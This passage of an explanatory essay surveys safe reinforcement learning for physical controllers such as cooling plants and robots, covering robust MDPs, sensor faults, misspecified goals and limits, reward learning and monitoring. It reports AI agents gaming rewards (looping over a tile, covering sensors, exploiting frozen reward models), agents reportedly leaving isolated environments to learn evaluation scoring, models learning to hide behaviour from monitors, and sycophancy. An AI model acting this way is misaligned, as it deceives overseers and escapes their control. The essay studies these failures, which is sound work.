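The agent controlled only about the last five centimetres of the movement. The team left the rest to standard motion planning because deep RL methods "lack the efficiency or safety guarantees" to control the arm from any starting point. Demonstrations made learning fast enough to run on a physical robot, and the speed cap, yielding arm and small workspace limited the damage the robot could do.

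### Planning for the worst case

A policy that starts well can still fail when a pump wears out or an engineer replaces a part. Hester is a co-author of a paper on this problem, which came out in 2019 and appeared at a conference the following year. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, used a robust MDP, which replaces the single set of transition probabilities *p* with a whole set of possibilities, 𝒫, called the uncertainty set. The aim is then:

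maximise over π the minimum over p in 𝒫 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The designers judge each policy by its worst expected result across the listed environments. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a less cautious "soft-robust" version, which uses the average result instead.

Take an invented case with two policies for the cooling plant and three conditions of the main pump.

| Policy | New pump | Worn pump | Half-blocked pump | Average | Worst |
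|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 900 | 200 | 683 | 200 |
| B | 680 | 670 | 640 | 663 | 640 |

A's average score is 20 points higher than B's, but B's worst score is 440 points higher than A's. The average also depends on how likely the designers think each condition is. If they give the blocked pump a weight of more than about 36% and split the rest equally, B has the higher average too. Neither figure covers a fourth condition that nobody listed, such as a leaking pipe. B might score 600 there, or it might score 0, despite its steady results in the first three columns.

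Mankowitz and colleagues built the worst case into each learning update. The agent acted in one normal environment, but for every action the algorithm also computed the state it would have led to in each of three variants. It then used the least valuable of those three states in the target. This is more pessimistic than the table, because the worst variant can change from one step to the next.

They tested the method on nine simulated tasks. For a walking figure, the three variants had thighs between 22.5 and 25 centimetres long, and the tests used thighs of 35 to 40 centimetres. The worst-case agent beat the ordinary one on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one on every task except a running "cheetah", and never outperformed the worst-case agent. On two of the tasks, they also checked whether the robust agents did better only because they had seen more data. Giving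 the ordinary agent three times as much training did not help, and training an agent in all three variants and averaging its errors worked less well than either robust version.

The robust agents' performance depended on which variants they trained on. In a pole-balancing task with test poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres, they were nearly optimal when the training set included a similar length. They did worse when the longest training pole was 3.5 metres, though still better than the ordinary agent. Including extreme conditions as a precaution can therefore reduce performance in the conditions the agent actually meets.

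The method also needs a way to compute what the same action would do in each variant, which here meant running several simulators. For a plant without an adequate simulator, engineers would first have to model it in several states of disrepair, including some it may never have been in.

### Several mild faults at once

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested how ordinary agents cope without this preparation. They first took policies trained under normal conditions and changed the simulation, for example the length of a pole or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely. When the changes were present during training, agents learned more slowly as the range of changes widened. In some runs the altered quantity drifted in one direction and then reset, like a machine that wears out until someone repairs it.

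They also simulated two kinds of sensor fault. A stuck sensor keeps reporting its last value, while a dropped one reports a default value. Both faults reduced performance significantly, although occasional stuck readings did less harm than dropped ones. This makes sense because an old temperature is usually closer to the current one than a default of zero is.

The most striking results came from combining problems. The "easy" combination delayed actions and observations by three steps and rewards by ten, and added a little noise. It also gave each sensor a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step, varied the machinery slightly, and added ten irrelevant inputs. The algorithms performed close to their best with any one of these problems alone. The table gives D4PG's average scores with all of the problems combined.

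| Task | No added problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid walker | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The other algorithm, DMPO, saw its score on the humanoid task fall from 788 to 1.3 at the easy setting. An engineer who tested for delays, noise and faulty sensors separately could approve an agent that fails when they occur together, as they may well do in an old building. The combined tests left out the safety constraints, so they measured how badly the agents walked but not how many limits they broke. Neither algorithm was designed for these conditions, and a robust agent might have done better.

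### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Amodei and colleagues argue that a system trained on one distribution of data and used on another should often perform well, and should also detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They report that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, yet often assign high confidence to their wrong transcriptions. An agent running a power grid might make the same kind of mistake and overload the grid because it wrongly concludes that a region is short of power.

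Of the approaches they discuss, training on several distributions is the closest to the robust MDP. They expect that such a system would still need to detect inputs too unfamiliar for it to handle, and a robust policy has no mechanism for this. With the leaking pipe, policy B would keep choosing settings as if the pump were new, worn or half-blocked, and the worst-case objective would not lead it to call an operator.

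They suggest that recognising trouble may be easier than coping with it. A method that estimates a model's error rate from unlabelled data only has to detect that the model's predictions in a strange environment are likely to be bad, without making good ones itself. The system then needs a sensible response, and asking for help may take too long in an emergency. A conservative fallback policy is another option, but in 2016 they knew of no work that had combined one with a method for detecting unfamiliar conditions.

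A watchdog controller does part of this job, but it reacts to a measurement rather than the unfamiliar conditions behind it, so it may act late or miss a danger that no sensor covers. Amodei and colleagues also warn that safety checks that depend on trained models can fail silently when the data change. The safety layer could fail this way, because its learned sensitivities may be wrong for a pump that has worn out since the engineers collected their logs.

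Google's cooling system came closer to what they ask for, because it discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. That protects the plant only if the system estimates its own uncertainty accurately in conditions it has never seen. The overconfident speech recognisers are a reason to test this before relying on it.

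## When the goal or the limits are wrongly specified

The methods described so far help an agent earn its reward and stay within its limits, but people have to specify both correctly first. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2019 that in many cases the owners of a system or product "do not have a clear picture of what they want to optimize". Engineers train an agent on one metric, then discover others that they also need to maintain or improve. Limits can be just as vague, because operators often take them for granted. Staff at the cooling plant may have known for years not to switch a pump on and off every few minutes, because it wears out the motor, but never written the rule down. These are specification problems, in which the written goal or limits differ from what the designers want.

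Besides talking to experts, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting each objective separately. If the reward combines electricity use and temperature, engineers should report a total for each, since a good overall score can hide the fact that a hall is too hot. They should also count violations of each limit separately. The researchers want engineers to look beyond averages too, because a factory needs an algorithm that works on every robot. Engineers can break results down by group of robots or users, or use conditional value at risk, which measures a policy's performance over the worst part of its results, such as the bottom 5%. Where owners cannot say how strict a limit should be, engineers can use a *budgeted MDP* to learn a policy for each level of the limit, then let the owners pick the trade-off they prefer.

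These are sensible ways to choose between things that someone already measures, but they don't reveal what is missing. For example, a report that lists electricity and temperature separately won't include pump wear unless someone asks for it.

### Mixing the reward with the limits

In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran an experiment on the trade-off between performance and safety. They trained agents on their four simulated tasks with a mixed reward:

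r = (1 − α)r_b + αr_c

Here r_b is the ordinary task reward, r_c is the number of limits the agent satisfies at that step, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The pole-balancing task, for example, had limits on the cart's position, its acceleration, and the pole's speed when nearly upright. As α rose, the agents quickly began to respect the limits, but when it rose too far, their task performance fell quickly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call this combined reward a naive way to handle safety and use it mainly to show how the goals conflict.

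Take an invented case with three limits. A fast behaviour scores 1 on the task and meets two of them. A slow behaviour scores 0.4 and meets all three. Their mixed rewards are:

fast: (1 − α) × 1 + α × 2 = 1 + α

slow: (1 − α) × 0.4 + α × 3 = 0.4 + 2.6α

The agent prefers the slow behaviour only when 1.6α exceeds 0.6, which means α above 0.375.

Now suppose the slow behaviour makes a pump vibrate until it breaks, and nobody has set a limit on vibration. The damage does not appear in r_c, so neither score changes, and changing α cannot train the agent to protect the pump. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 makes things worse, because the agent switches to the slow behaviour and breaks the pump. The engineers would see fewer recorded violations even though the plant had become less safe.

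### Side effects and reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues describe the missing limit as one case of a general problem. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may do great damage for a tiny gain. Designers can penalise a cleaning robot for breaking a vase, but they may not be able to list everything else it could break.

Amodei and colleagues therefore look for a general penalty on side effects. The simplest version penalises any difference between the present state and the starting state, but the agent would then also resist changes made by people. A better version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. However, doing nothing can be harmful, as when a robot stops while carrying a heavy box. They suggest using a policy known to be safe as the baseline instead. A cooling plant's old controller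 can often serve as this baseline, but a robot doing a new job may not have a known safe policy.

Their list includes several causes of reward hacking, and at least two could affect a cooling plant. One is that an agent can usually measure progress toward its goal only through imperfect sensors. If a hall's thermometer hangs beside a vent, the agent can keep the reading at 25°C by blowing cold air on the thermometer while the servers at the far end overheat. Replacing the heat penalty with a strict limit would not help, because the limit would use the same thermometer.

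Another cause is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people make it a target. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

A third cause is that an agent able to act more broadly could tamper with the physical system that computes its reward. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had left the environments meant to isolate them, apparently in large part to learn how an evaluation was scored.

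The scoring exploit that agents typically find in Road Runner, one of the Atari games used to test DQfD, is a much milder example. The best human demonstration scored 20,200 points. DQfD outscored the agent trained without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps and matched it after that, so it probably found the exploit too. This is a success on a benchmark that measures points, but it would count as reward hacking if the designers had wanted an agent that plays like the demonstrator.

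### Which failures correct themselves

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), who worked at DeepMind at the same time as Hester, turned several of these problems into small tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In each test, an agent moves around a grid and receives a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers really want. The test poses a robustness problem if the reward and performance functions are the same, and a specification problem if they differ. In these terms, the safety layer and the robust MDP address robustness, because they take the limits and the reward as correct. Vague objectives and unstated limits are specification problems.

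Leike and colleagues argue that specification probably deserves higher priority than robustness. An agent that becomes more robust usually earns more reward, so it has an incentive to fix its own robustness failures but not to correct a faulty reward.

The results in "AI Safety Gridworlds" support the point about faulty rewards. In one test, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can collect points by moving back and forth over a single tile instead of completing laps. In another, the agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to exploit the faulty rewards in both tests.

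The evidence that robustness failures correct themselves is weaker. In the lava test, agents trained for a million steps to reach a goal without falling into a lake of lava. When Leike and colleagues then shifted the lake's edge by one cell, the average scores were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, and some agents ran straight into the lava. Agents have an incentive to be robust only to the conditions they meet in training. These agents had no reason to leave a safety margin during training, since each extra step lowered their score by a point.

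A second test put a robot on an island where touching water breaks it and ends the episode. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, and a real robot would have broken the first time.

In a third test, the agent could drink some whisky for 5 extra points, after which it moved at random most of the time and took much longer to reach a gold coin worth 50. Avoiding the whisky would have earned more points throughout training, but Rainbow still learned to drink it. A version of Rainbow with a different learning rule, Sarsa, learned to walk around it.

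The argument therefore works best where an agent can fail many times without doing much harm. It is a poor reason to give robustness lower priority in a plant where one failure could destroy the equipment. It also leaves out the designers, who have a strong incentive to correct a faulty reward if they notice it. However, Leike and colleagues chose their problems with very powerful agents in mind, and they describe these problems as complementary to the short-term problems of deploying today's systems.

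### Learning the goal from people

One way to let people correct a faulty reward is to learn the reward from their judgements. Leike and colleagues list Hester's work on demonstrations among the methods for doing this, but it is a slightly loose fit because DQfD still needs a reward function and used the game score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI replaced that score with a learned reward, while keeping DQfD as the learning algorithm and reusing its demonstrations.

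An annotator watches two clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, predicts a reward for each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted totals for the two clips, the model gives the first clip this chance of being preferred:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For example, if the totals are 2 and 1, P is about 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the annotator's choices. In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that chose by the real game score, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one. With up to 6,800 comparisons per game, the method beat pure imitation on seven of nine games.

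To test for reward hacking, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. When an annotator kept comparing clips during training, such failures did not persist, because the annotator could see the exploit and mark it down.

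Human annotators also introduced problems. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit at the restart. The annotators were contractors doing what seemed reasonable, and a plant's own experts could make similar mistakes.

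This is good evidence that continued feedback can stop reward hacking in a game. In a plant, the feedback would come only after the agent had used the exploit on real equipment. The annotators labelled new clips about once every 1.2 million steps. At one decision every five minutes, that interval would be more than 11 years. A real plant would need far more frequent checks, and its equipment would still have to withstand whatever happened between them.

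*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a DeepMind method that collects user feedback beforehand. It first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, using records such as random behaviour or safe demonstrations. The system then uses this model to generate hypothetical behaviour for a user to label. Some of this behaviour has a high predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking, and some has a low predicted reward, which can reveal dangers. The rest is either unfamiliar or hard for the reward model to score. The agent starts work only when the user is satisfied with the reward model.

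Leike and Reddy tested the method on a navigation task with a trap that agents would rarely meet in training. ReQueST learned where the trap was from labels on imagined visits, and its agent avoided the trap completely when the researchers moved the starting point next to it. Methods that collected labels only from real behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap. ReQueST also outperformed them in a car-racing game.

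Unlike the safety layer, ReQueST does not need a list of limits in advance. But it needs a model that is accurate about dangerous states, which the records of a well-run plant rarely contain. The user also has to recognise the danger on seeing it. The tests used simulated users and simple environments, and Leike and Reddy acknowledge that good models are hard to get for visually complex environments.

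### Mistakes and misalignment

A more recent Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), separates these failures differently. It sets out how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper distinguishes *mistakes*, where the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm the developer did not intend, from *misalignment*, where the system knowingly causes such harm. In its example of a mistake, an agent overloads a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

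"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. It covers any harm with an *intrinsic* cause, meaning one in the system or its training, such as a wrong reward function. If a cooling agent overheats a hall because the designers set the heat penalty too low, that is misalignment by this definition, even though nobody would suspect the agent of intending harm. If the hall overheats because of a blocked vent that no sensor detects, that is a mistake instead. The unlisted limit on vibration is harder to classify, because the designers left it out of the reward but may also have given the agent no information about vibration.

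Shah and colleagues leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, so they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misalignment. They still list four measures against mistakes: making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, releasing it in stages, and using "shields" that verify that its actions are safe. A safety layer does a similar job to a shield, so much of the work on limits that Hester co-wrote belongs with what Google DeepMind treats as ordinary engineering, while the unclear objectives that he and his co-authors reported belong with misalignment. A cooling plant would fall outside the paper's scope in either case, because even a fatal self-driving car crash does not meet the paper's threshold for severe harm.

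For misalignment, they propose better human oversight with help from AI, training on a wider range of situations, and monitoring that treats the model like an untrusted employee. They warn that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal could teach the system to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave nearly opposite advice: the controller should account for the limits itself so that it does not rely on its watchdog. Both could be right for their own systems, because an agent cannot easily hide an overheated hall from well-placed thermometers, but a language model might learn to write text that satisfies its checker.

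Shah and colleagues also give an example of how a language model can learn the wrong goal from feedback. In one experiment, a model's assessment of an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time, possibly because human raters had preferred answers that matched their own views. This resembles what happened with the annotators in Pong and Breakout, although flattery is harder to notice than a missed ball in a game.

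### Constrained training for robot models

Researchers now use constrained RL on much more general systems than cooling controllers. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which treats training such a model as a constrained MDP with a limit on each safety cost. The designers also have to define what counts as unsafe and find situations that provoke unsafe behavior, so they still face the specification problem.

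*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports an average safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, with a higher success rate. The method uses camera images to estimate where the robot can operate safely. It trains the robot to earn reward within that region and to recover near the edge. A vision-language model assigns the costs by scoring images against a written rubric, so nobody has to label them by hand.

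A rubric lets designers describe a danger in words when they have no sensor for it, so it may help with limits that are easier to state than to measure. But designers can still leave something out of the rubric, and a robot might learn to exploit errors in the scores, as the Atari agents exploited errors in their frozen reward models. The 57% reduction covers only costs that the benchmarks measure.

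Other teams have kept closer to the older methods. *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to a finished model, on the grounds that RL alone usually treats safety as a soft objective. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts collisions in a learned video model and trains the robot on those predictions. This resembles ReQueST's use of imagined behaviour, but SafeDojo's designers decide beforehand which danger to avoid.

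### Controllers with few actuators

An engineer could reasonably reply that most of this does not apply to a cooling plant. Amodei and colleagues accepted in 2016 that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the day, or could be corrected without much harm. Their example is an advertising system with a faulty feedback loop, which loses some revenue until someone replaces it. A controller that sets pumps and valves cannot edit its reward or flatter an operator. Engineers can inspect every action it can take and forbid any that look suspicious.

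This reply is strong for tampering and most side effects, because both need an agent with some reach. It is weaker for bad measurements and missing limits. A controller with only one vent can still blow cold air on a badly placed thermometer, and a controller with a single pump can still wear it out if nobody has limited how often the pump may switch on and off. Amodei and colleagues also warned that even in existing systems, reward hacking can take substantial engineering effort to fix and can go unnoticed inside a larger system.
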